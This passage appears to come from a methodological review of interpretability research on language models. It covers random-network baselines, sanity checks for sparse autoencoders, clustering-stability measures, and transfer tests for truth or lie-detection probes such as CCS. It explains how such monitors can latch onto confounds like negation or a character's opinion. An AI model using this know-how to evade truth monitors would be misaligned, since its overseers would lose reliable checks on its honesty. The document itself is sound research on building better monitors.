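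The paper reproduces the mistake on BERT, a language model from 2018, with its trained weights replaced by random ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and checked whether the principal components in each layer correlated with the review's sentiment. Even in this untrained network, several components correlated with sentiment at the 5% significance level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than guessing. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but it would not rule out results that are well above chance and yet no better than a random network's.

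For those cases, the paper proposes repeating the whole analysis on B randomised networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of null results at least as good) / (B + 1).

Suppose a search for a truth direction gives an AUROC of 0.82 on the trained model. The researcher makes 99 copies of the model with random weights and repeats every step on each, including the choice of the direction's sign. If three copies reach 0.82 or more, p = (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04.

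The formula adds 1 because it counts the trained model's result along with the others. If training made no difference, then with 99 random networks that result would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less would be at most 5%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 random networks and just under 0.05 for 20. Choosing the sign again for each random network gives it the same advantage from the labels as the trained model.

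The kind of randomisation determines what the test can show:

- **Random weights throughout** test whether the result depends on training at all.
- **Random layers with trained embeddings** (the vectors that represent single tokens before the first layer) test whether the layers add anything to what the separate tokens already contain.
- **A partly trained network** tests whether the result depends on the later stages of training.
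- **A random rotation of the activations** tests claims about individual neurons. It is useless for a direction found by principal component analysis, because the direction rotates with the data and gives exactly the same scores. Every null result then equals the real one, and p = 1.

In an appendix, the paper applies the test with 100 randomised networks. Probes for film-review sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on random networks only in the middle layers. A third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and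 the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones.

BERT's activations may still contain information about sentiment despite these results. Words such as "dreadful" reveal a lot about a review, and a random network's activations still carry information about those words. The test measures what training adds, which matters for a claim about what the model has learned. It matters less for monitoring, where the score only has to be accurate.

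A randomised network should separate true statements from false ones less well than it separates positive sentiment from negative, because the words "The Moon is smaller than the Earth" don't show that the statement is true without some knowledge of astronomy. If the network still separates new true statements from new false ones, the two groups probably differ in wording, for example because the false statements are longer. The researcher should then fix the dataset before interpreting any direction found with it.

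### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure. The examples here apply them to a truth direction.

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the sample, seed or settings, or ignores the number of tests | One of 500 components correlates with truth by luck |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Truth lies along a curve, but the search considers only straight lines |
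| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Truth and the astronomer's opinion always coincide in the data |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | A high AUROC serves as evidence that the model uses the direction |

Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and randomised networks help with the mismatch. The paper treats non-identifiability as the most fundamental problem, because no amount of evidence determines the answer.

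Its smallest example is a system with an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Suppose a researcher tests an explanation by setting every part it leaves out to 0 and checking that the output still equals X. An explanation passes this test whether it includes only A, only B, or both. Choosing the simplest explanation rules out "both" but doesn't decide between A and B, and neither does testing more inputs. But if the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1. The B-only explanation predicts 0, so it fails. Forcing B to 1 while X is 0 rules out the A-only explanation in the same way, which leaves the explanation that includes both.

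The CCS losses have the same problem, because any yes-or-no property can satisfy them. A comparison with random networks does not help, because the model may have learned about both truth and the astronomer's opinion during training, and directions for both would then score better than those from every random network. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, or adding tests on which they disagree. In the realisable case, where some explanation fits everything exactly, adding tests can only shorten the list.

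### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders have received some of the most thorough tests of this kind. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, a separate language model described the texts that activated the feature. The model then used this description to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the feature. The researchers scored these judgments with AUROC.

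In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, and on the largest model the curves overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared. A good description therefore shows that a feature responds to something recognisable in the text, but not that the model learned to compute the feature.

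Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve structure that the text already has. A random network turns a rare word such as "serendipitous" into much the same pattern each time. An autoencoder can give that pattern its own feature, and "the word serendipitous" is an easy description to write and check.

The trained and random models did differ in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random models, features tended to respond to one token or a few at every layer. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as it would if features there responded to broader ideas. This is a useful check because a feature for true statements should also respond to many different words. It does not measure abstraction directly, though, since a feature could respond to a hundred words because they all tend to appear in encyclopaedias.

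Heap and colleagues cite other work that found clearer differences between trained and random models. In a study by Bricken and colleagues, the scores of descriptions distinguished trained from random models with only one layer. In work by Karvonen and colleagues on models of chess games, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A chess concept such as a knight fork may not correspond to any single rare token, so a random network has less to preserve. These results suggest that the comparison is most informative when the target concept cannot be read from individual words.

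### Autoencoders with random parts

Randomising the autoencoder instead of the language model tests whether training the autoencoder finds better features than chance would. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each data point. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real models.

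Researchers trained four types of autoencoder with the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data (their "explained variance"). But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered only 3 out of 3,200 with comparable explained variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, especially rare ones. If deception is rare in the training text, its feature could easily be among those missing.

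The researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with partly random ones on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. The table gives results for one common type of autoencoder. The probing column shows how accurately the best single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, with 0.50 being the accuracy of guessing. The editing column shows how well changing the features alters one fact in the model's output without disturbing others.

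| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random activation patterns | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained autoencoders. The baselines and trained autoencoders scored 0.69 and 0.72 respectively on probing, 0.73 and 0.72 on editing, and 0.87 and 0.90 on the quality of descriptions. The researchers present this as a criticism of the tests rather than of autoencoders in general.

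"Match" slightly overstates the result, because the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines and neither does well on both tests. Across all the models and baselines in an appendix, the fully trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three random seeds for each.

The baseline that stays close to a random start can still learn a great deal. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction made of 0.8 times the starting vector plus 0.6 times any perpendicular vector, both of unit length, meets this limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with the perpendicular vector. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers also tested a stricter limit of 0.95, which caps the similarity with a perpendicular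 vector at about 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, which supports their view that these scores depend little on finding exact directions.

Trained features outperformed random ones in *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026), which uses an autoencoder to help predict the outcomes of clinical trials. Shen compared the autoencoder's 65,536 features with an untrained random dictionary of the same size, built on the same activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Experts had labelled trial documents with 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy. For each attribute, Shen chose the best single feature on half of the trials and tested it on the other half. Detection required meeting a threshold of 0.5 on the F1 score, which combines how many cases a feature finds with how many of its detections are correct. Trained features detected 58 attributes, and random ones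 detected 19.

Shen also had one language model name the features that a predictor of trial completion relied on, and asked a second to use only each name to find the passages that activated the feature. This worked for 46% of trained features and 20% of random ones. When the passages included some that activated the feature only weakly, the success rates fell to 25% and 4%. This test is harder because a name can fit a feature's strongest examples but not its weaker ones. The fall from 46% to 25% means that many names for trained features, like those for random ones, fitted only the strongest examples.

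## Stability across seeds, samples and definitions

A direction can pass a comparison with chance and still depend on which texts the researcher happened to collect. Levine and Domany, in *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity*, give the example of a scientist who records the weight and shade of some mice, all of one type. The measurements for this type spread over a figure 8 with a narrow neck. The scientist's sample happens to have a gap at the neck, which most other samples would not have, so the scientist finds two clusters and wrongly concludes that there are two types of mouse. The scientist has only one sample, but can imitate new ones by drawing random subsets of it and clustering each.

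### Running the search again

For a direction in a language model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw two random subsamples, each with (say) 80% of the questions. Keep contrast pairs and rewordings of a question together, or the subsamples will be more alike than they seem.
2. Rerun the whole search on each, including the subtraction of means and any choice of layer or seed.
3. Match the results. The numbering of the groups and the sign of the direction are arbitrary, so try both assignments and keep the one that agrees better. With sparse autoencoders, each feature needs a partner.
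4. Measure the agreement, then repeat with new subsamples, perhaps 100 times, and take the average.

Two independent 80% subsamples have about 64% of all questions in common, so part of their agreement comes from shared data. Smaller subsamples overlap less, which makes the test harder to pass, but they may be too small to show the structure. Von Luxburg (2010) describes this trade-off in *Clustering stability* and says it is hard to quantify. Measured instability also tends to rise with the number of clusters, even in data with no groups, so some researchers divide it by the instability measured on reference data without structure.

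Changing the seed is a different test from changing the texts, because a new seed changes only the starting point of the optimisation. PCA has no random starting point, so it always returns the same line on the same data, even if other data would give a different one.

### Agreement between groupings

The Rand index compares two groupings of the same texts by looking at every pair of texts. The groupings agree about a pair if both put the two texts together or both keep them apart. The index is the share of pairs on which they agree. Since two random groupings also agree on many pairs, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

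ARI = (Rand index − expected value) / (1 − expected value).

The expected value is the average for random groupings with the same group sizes. Identical groupings have an ARI of 1, and random ones average 0.

Suppose two runs each divide ten texts into two groups of five, and after matching, eight texts are in the same group both times. The runs agree on 29 of the 45 pairs, so the Rand index is 0.64. The value expected by chance is 0.51, which gives an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.28. Flipping a direction's sign just swaps the names of the groups, so it doesn't change the ARI.

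One number for the whole grouping can hide a difference between its parts. The statistician Christian Hennig noted that some clusters may be very stable and others extremely unstable within the same clustering, and proposed scoring each cluster separately. For each resample, the researcher finds the new cluster most similar to the original one by the Jaccard coefficient,

J(A, B) = (number of texts in both A and B) / (number of texts in A or B).

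In the example, each original group has five texts and its closest match has four of them plus one other, so J = 4/6 = 0.67. R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling* gives guide values for the average J over many resamples. A valid, stable cluster should reach 0.75, and a highly stable one 0.85. Between 0.6 and 0.75 there may be a pattern, but it is doubtful which points belong to it. An inflexible method can also produce clusters that are stable but not valid, according to the same page.

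*Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)* (Wycik, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these checks in one software package. In each round, CARVE clusters two subsamples and calculates the ARI on the items they share. It also trains a classifier on the groups from one subsample, applies it to the items left out, and compares its predictions with a fresh clustering of those items. Over many rounds, it records how often each pair of items falls in the same group. For a truth direction, this record would show which statements often switch groups from round to round.

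Wycik and colleagues consider stability necessary but not sufficient, because simple groupings are often very stable without giving any scientific insight. They therefore added the classifier, but it does not help when the search has found a salient rival concept, since it can learn to predict the astronomer's opinion as easily as the truth.

### Agreement between directions

For two directions w and w′, the usual measure is the cosine similarity, with the sign removed:

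|w · w′| / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖).

Some searches return several directions, which together span a plane or a larger subspace. Principal angles compare two such subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any line in one and any line in the other. The second is the smallest such angle when each line must be perpendicular to the one already chosen in its subspace, and so on. If the columns of A and the columns of B form orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of these angles.

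For example, one run might return the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0). No direction from the second run matches one from the first, since the absolute cosines between them are all 0.6 or 0.8. But both pairs span the same plane, so both principal angles are zero.

A low cosine does not mean that two directions sort texts differently. The correlation between their scores is

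wᵀΣw′ / √(wᵀΣw × w′ᵀΣw′),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much the entries vary and how they vary together. The cosine leaves Σ out. The table gives two cases in which the cosine misleads. The first is a two-dimensional version of an example from the discussion under Roger's post on CCS.

| Positions of the texts | w | w′ | Cosine | Texts sorted the same way |
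|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | all |
| (±1, ±10), four equally common combinations | (1, 0) | (0.98, 0.2) | 0.98 | half |

In the second case, w′ points almost the same way as w, but the second axis varies so much that even a small weight on it determines the sign of the score. The scores on a common set of texts are therefore worth comparing as well as the directions.

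### Twenty probes at right angles

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger trained a series of CCS probes, each restricted to directions orthogonal to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, with all the datasets combined, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 probes.

Yet when Roger ran ordinary CCS with ten seeds, it found roughly the same direction each time, at least on datasets where it was accurate. Someone who tested only seeds would have concluded that there was one truth direction and missed at least 19 others.

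Roger argued that picking out the model's beliefs from so many candidates could be hard. Combinations of the probes often work too, so choosing among them would take at least 20 bits of information rather than the few Burns had hoped for. Burns replied that many different planes can separate two clusters that are far apart, and that the important question was how many of the probes would give different answers.

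On a yes-or-no question, the first two probes disagree only when one of them is wrong, so their accuracy limits how often they can disagree. If one is wrong on 8% of questions and the other on 9%, they disagree on at most 17%. This supports Burns on these datasets, which Roger had chosen because a labelled probe could classify them with at least 90% accuracy. It doesn't show how often the probes would disagree on harder questions. In the first row of the table, the two directions sort every text alike, but they would give opposite answers for a new text at (1, −1).

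Roger also removed the direction between the average activations for true and false texts, and the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes then fell to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign of only one truth-like feature. However, removing that direction makes the two averages coincide, whatever had made them differ. A commenter got the same result from artificial data with two separate dimensions that each predicted the label, so the experiment can't distinguish one feature from several. A more direct test would be to collect the questions on which the probes disagree and look for what they have in common.

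### When a wrong grouping is bound to be stable

In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved that stability may have little to do with whether a clustering is right. Their theorem covers methods that minimise an objective, as k-means does, and come close to the best possible value when the sample is large enough. Such a method is stable if the whole population has a single best clustering by that objective.

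The proof is short. Let C₁ and C₂ be the clusterings from two samples, and let d measure the distance between clusterings. Then

d(C₁, C₂) ≤ d(C₁, C*) + d(C*, C₂).

Both terms on the right shrink towards zero as the samples grow, so the two clusterings become alike. The argument works whether or not C* is a sensible grouping.

K-means with two clusters always splits a large sample of evenly spread scores near the middle, so the split is stable even though the gap statistic would reject two clusters.

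Instability can be just as uninformative. If the scores are spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, and the researcher asks for three clusters, k-means has to split one of the intervals. Splitting either is equally good, so the result changes from sample to sample. If a little of the weight moves from the first interval to the second, splitting the second becomes the only best solution, and the result is stable. Three is the wrong number of clusters in both cases. Ben-David, Pál and Simon later showed, in *Stability of k-Means Clustering*, that the number of optimal solutions fully determines whether k-means is stable in this sense.

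Von Luxburg, who co-wrote the 2006 paper, later assessed stability more favourably. The theorem assumes a method that always finds the best solution, whereas real k-means can get stuck in a worse one, depending on where it starts. If the researcher asks for too many clusters, different starting points tend to split different groups, so the results differ considerably between runs. With the right number, the results tend to be stable. By 2010 this had been proved only for a simple case, two well-separated bell curves on a line, but von Luxburg expected it to hold more widely.

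This defence doesn't help much with truth directions. Von Luxburg concludes that if a researcher asks for too few clusters, the results may be stable or unstable depending on small details of the data. A search for truth always asks for two clusters, but there are four if the activations separate texts by both truth and the astronomer's opinion.

The two-axis example, where the character's opinion has four times the variance of truth, shows how stable a wrong answer can be. In a sample of 100 questions, chance correlation between truth and opinion typically tilts the first principal component about 4° from the opinion axis. No answer changes unless the tilt exceeds 63°, so nearly every resample gives the same grouping by opinion, with an ARI of 1.

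If truth and opinion had equal variance, the first component would lie along one diagonal or the other, depending on the sign of their correlation in the sample. The researcher would see the direction change between samples and might look for a second property. If opinion had slightly more variance, the direction would be stable across large enough samples, and the researcher would lose this warning. In the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment, CCS was the only method with a similar warning sign, because its results changed with the seed.

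Resampling cannot remove a correlation that is present throughout the dataset, just as Michener could not have learned what the adult bees looked like by sampling more larval characters.

### Features that do not return

Sparse autoencoders can learn different features from different random seeds, which counts against them if instability is a bad sign. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one to maximise average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

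Two autoencoders shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders were larger. Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it identified texts that activated the feature. The feature's cosine similarity to its partner in the other autoencoder was only about 0.10. Someone who searched one autoencoder for a "deception" feature and found nothing might therefore find one by training another with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather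 than a complete list of what the model uses.

The missing features may also be present in another form. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature had a match in the other runs, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. More training reduced the share of these unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8%.

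To see how features could fail to reappear across seeds, they made artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions of their own, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 in almost every run, but recovered features from the plane in only about a quarter of runs. As in the example with two principal angles of zero, different sets of directions can describe points in a plane about equally well, so runs with different seeds learn different sets.

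Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. A classifier trained to recognise one autoencoder's unstable features from their directions worked almost as well on another autoencoder, so the unstable features lie in much the same region each time. Because this region is large, with about 60% as many dimensions as the whole activation space by one measure, finding it again is weak evidence for any particular feature within it. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that other causes may explain some of the instability.

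If a second run doesn't recover the same truth direction, researchers should compare the subspaces found by the two runs before dismissing it. If truth is represented in a plane, the runs may find different directions within that plane. The researcher can then claim to have found the plane, but not a single special direction in it.

Checking stability did reveal one problem that other scores had not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly. In the trained model, removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to punctuation and fragments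 of words.

However, choosing an autoencoder for stability alone can mean accepting worse reconstruction. An older design that penalises the sum of the feature values had almost no unstable features (0.3%) but explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK autoencoder with about as many active features per input.

### Changing what counts as true

A researcher can also keep the model and the texts fixed and change the definition of the concept. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is correct within a cartoon, but the city doesn't exist. Whether the statement counts as true depends on what the researcher means by "true". If a small change of definition moved many ordinary facts across the boundary, it would be hard to say which concept the direction tracked.

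Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested this on 21 models, using statements about cities, medical treatments and the meanings of words. They trained a probe on labelled data to separate true statements from all others, including false, fictional and invented ones. One invented statement was "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", in which neither name is real. They then relabelled either the fictional or the invented statements as true, retrained the probe, and measured the retraction rate, which is the share of ordinary true statements accepted by the original probe that the retrained one rejected. If the original probe accepts 200 true statements and the retrained one rejects 8 of them, the retraction rate is 4%.

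The median rates were low: under 2% for cities, 4% for medical treatments and 8% for word definitions. Dies and colleagues also tried a version with prompts. They put 100 statements from one of these groups before a question and asked the model whether an ordinary true statement was true, false or neither. Many more statements changed sides:

| Statements placed in the prompt | Cities | Word definitions |
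|---|---|---|
| Invented, with letter patterns like those of real names | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with letter patterns like those of fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional and correct within the story | 17% | 29% |

Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar statements are more disruptive than familiar fiction. The prompting results support this for cities and word definitions. The probes differ only slightly, and their order varies by subject.

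The gap between probes and prompts is harder to interpret because retraining a probe leaves the activations of the test statements unchanged, while adding 100 strange sentences to the prompt changes the model's input. The low rates for probes therefore don't show that the model's representation of truth would remain stable under such a prompt. Applying the original probe to activations recorded with those sentences in the prompt would test this.

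The retraction rate also covers only true statements. Relabelling a group as true gives the probe more positive examples, which may make it more likely to classify any statement as true. A probe that classified every statement as true would have a retraction rate of zero. Ruling this out would also require counting the false statements that change from being classified as false to being classified as true.

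In an unsupervised search, which has no labels to change, a researcher can vary the definition of the concept by rewording the contrast pairs. They could end each pair with "true" and "false", then with "correct" and "incorrect", and compare the scores on the same statements. Adding statements about a fictional place, such as Bikini Bottom, to the test set would show whether the two versions give similar scores to statements about fiction.

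## Held-out data and transfer to new kinds of statement

A monitor has to score texts that did not exist when the researcher searched for the direction. With labels, the researcher can prepare for this by scoring texts that the search did not use and comparing the scores with the right answers. Without labels, statisticians also cluster the held-out texts and check whether the groups found in the original texts predict the groups found in the held-out ones.

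### Predicting groups in new data

Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, turn this idea into a procedure. For a chosen number of groups, k:

1. Split the texts at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Cluster each half separately into k groups.
3. Assign each test text to the nearest of the training half's cluster centres.
4. For each test cluster, calculate the share of its pairs of texts that step 3 also puts together.
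5. Take the lowest share among the k clusters, then repeat with new splits and average.

In symbols, for one split,

ps(k) = min over j of [1 / nⱼ(nⱼ − 1)] Σ D(i, i′),

where nⱼ is the number of texts in test cluster j and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different texts in that cluster. D(i, i′) is 1 if the training centres put the two texts in the same group and 0 otherwise. Like the ARI, the formula uses only pairs, so a direction's sign makes no difference.

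Suppose the test half has ten texts in two clusters of five. The training centres keep one cluster whole but put one text from the other in the wrong group. In that second cluster, 6 of the 10 pairs stay together, so the prediction strength is 0.6. One misplaced text in a cluster of 50 would give 0.96.

Tibshirani and Walther choose the largest number of groups with a prediction strength of at least 0.8 or 0.9. A single group always scores 1, so one possible result is that the data has no separate groups. They tried the method on gene activity in 85 breast cancer patients, among whom an earlier study had found at least four types of tumour. With hierarchical clustering, two groups scored 0.53 and four scored 0.34, both well below the threshold.

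Prediction strength measures how much a grouping varies between samples, not how far it is from the true grouping. Tibshirani and Walther could not estimate that distance well when they used fewer groups than the data contained. A large sample of evenly spread scores split into two groups therefore passes this check, just as it passes a stability test.

In the earlier example with two axes, the split by the character's opinion would also pass. But if the researcher clusters the points in the plane and tries larger values of k, four groups pass too, one for each combination of truth and opinion. The rule selects the larger number of groups, so the researcher can see that opinion is not the only property dividing the texts. Trying more than two groups is therefore useful even when the concept has only two values.

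A classifier can replace the cluster centres, as in CARVE. In one example, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) trains a classifier on 70% of the observations and compares its predictions with a new clustering of the other 30%. The two matched closely for all four clusters in one dataset, but in another the classifier confused two of the clusters.

In 2022, Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix published a systematic framework for validating clusterings on separate data. Researchers can use such data to check a direction in two main ways. They can apply the direction to the new data with everything fixed, including the means they subtract, the layer and the threshold. This tests the direction itself, and a monitor applies a direction in the same way. Or they can repeat the search on the new data, which tests the method. The method might pass even though the direction fails, if each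 dataset has a good direction that doesn't work on the other.

### How different the new data is

Held-out data can differ from the original data a little or a lot, and each kind of difference can expose different rivals.

| What changes | Example | A rival it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sample | More sentences about cities | An accident of the first sample |
| Topic | From cities to inventions | Something specific to place names |
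| Grammatical form | "Tripoli is not a city in Libya" | Whether the words usually go together |
| Task | From recalling a fact to counting | Familiarity of the statement |
| Situation | A user insists on a wrong answer | Agreement with the user |

Testing a direction on a new topic helps rule out a rival concept only if the topic includes enough statements on which the rival and the truth disagree. For example, if common belief is right about 95% of statements on cities and 95% of statements on inventions, moving from cities to inventions does not help the researcher tell whether the direction tracks truth or common belief.

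Held-out samples of the same kind also share the dataset's flaws. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, used a dataset of statements about pictures that the model could not see. Without a caption, a probe should be right 50% of the time. A variant of CCS, trained without captions, was right 63% of the time even though its scores hardly responded to captions. A known fault of the dataset is that a statement's wording often reveals whether it is true, so testing on more statements from the same dataset would only confirm the 63%.

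### Labels in a search without labels

A held-out score is too high if the researcher used the test labels to make any earlier choice. The obvious case is choosing the sign of the direction, but using those labels to choose the layer, the prompt or the run can also inflate the score.

If all 29 layers of a model classify a test set of 50 statements at chance, each layer's accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. If the layers were independent, the best of them would typically score about 64%, two standard deviations above 50%. The layers of a real model resemble each other, so the gain from choosing the best one would be smaller.

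Vicidomini measured how much choosing the best layer raises the score. On 45 pairs of common facts, the unsupervised line had an AUROC of 0.938 at its best layer. Vicidomini then swapped "true" and "false" at random within the pairs and repeated the procedure, including the scan over layers. In 200 repetitions, the AUROC at the best layer averaged 0.588, and only 5% of the results were above 0.664. Choosing the best layer therefore explains part of the gap between 0.5 and 0.938, but not most of it.

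Choosing a prompt can matter as much. In the CommonClaim experiment described earlier, the first principal component's score differed by 13 points between the default prompt and the literal instructions. Anyone who tried both and reported the better result would have used the labels to gain those points. Keeping the most accurate of several runs, rather than the one with the lowest loss, has the same problem.

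Omitting the final punctuation can leak the answer. Vicidomini ended each sentence with a full stop and read the activation there, so both sentences in a pair ended with the same token. The AUROC before the first layer was then exactly 0.5, as it should be. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer word itself, and the average AUROC before the first layer was 0.534.

The remedy is to make every choice on one labelled set, then report the score on another set without further changes. As with resampling, both members of a pair should go in the same set.

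### Probes that failed on "not"

Azaria and Mitchell had already tested their truth probes on new topics by training on five subjects, such as cities and animals, and testing on a sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b and also tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" in place of "The earth orbits the sun". The probes were four-layer neural networks trained on labelled statements, and they were tested on three of the model's layers.

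| Test statements | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements on a topic left out of training | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements, with no negations in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, with some negations in training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

For the bottom row, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the ordinary version of every test statement and on negated statements about the other subject. Accuracy was still low, which they took as evidence that the original probes had found only a correlate of truth.

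A probe unaffected by the word "not" would give each negated statement the same score as the original, so it would be right on negated facts about 19% of the time. The probes were right 37–41% of the time, which suggests that "not" affected their scores, though not by enough.

The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 550 of the roughly 16,000 statements in the ordinary training data, or about 3%, were negated company statements. A probe could do well in training even if it made many mistakes on negations.

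### A second direction for polarity

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains the failure with the two directions that came up earlier in Vicidomini's mixed sentences. The general truth direction ranks true statements above false ones with or without "not", while the polarity direction reverses that ranking for negated statements.

Let T be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let P be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Ignoring everything else, the activation is

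h = T g + T P p,

where g is a vector along the general truth direction and p is a vector along the polarity direction. For affirmative statements this becomes T(g + p), so a probe trained only on them will point along w = g + p. If g and p are perpendicular, the probe's scores are

- T(‖g‖² + ‖p‖²) on affirmative statements, and
- T(‖g‖² − ‖p‖²) on negated ones.

If p is longer than g, the probe's score on negated statements has the wrong sign, so it ranks false ones above true ones. If p and g are equally long, its accuracy on negated statements is at chance. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels p and leaves the general direction, g.

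Vicidomini's results on a small model fit this account. A direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction reached 0.954. Bürger and colleagues report that their classifier distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

This partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann. The activations did contain something that separates true from false under negation, but the older probes had mixed it with something else. The researchers had to know that negation was the problem before they could collect data to fix it. An unsupervised search on only affirmative statements would find the mixture, and testing on held-out affirmative statements would not reveal the problem.

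### Does a correlate count as a representation?

Yetman replies to Levinstein and Herrmann on different grounds, arguing that "not all correlations are spurious." Even if their probes found only a correlate of truth, its presence in the activations would still reduce uncertainty about whether a statement is true, so the activations would carry information about truth indirectly. Yetman compares this to cells in the visual cortex, which respond to patterns of light on the retina. The brain processes their activity as information about objects.

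Yetman also argues that robustness depends on the task. A rule that works across the situations a researcher wants to explain may be robust enough, even if it fails elsewhere. On this view, failure on negated statements matters a great deal for a claim about truth in general, and less for one about how the model handles simple affirmative facts.

The reply shows that activations may carry information about truth even when a probe fails a transfer test, but it does not justify calling the direction "truth" everywhere it is applied. Patterns of light are a good guide to objects in most places people look, whereas the correlate in these probes became misleading when one common word was added. Carrying information is not enough for representation on Yetman's account, which also requires the model to use the information in its behaviour.

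### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer over a wider range. They trained labelled probes on five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical, such as a valid chain of "if" statements
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
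- ethical, such as telling a jury the correct information.

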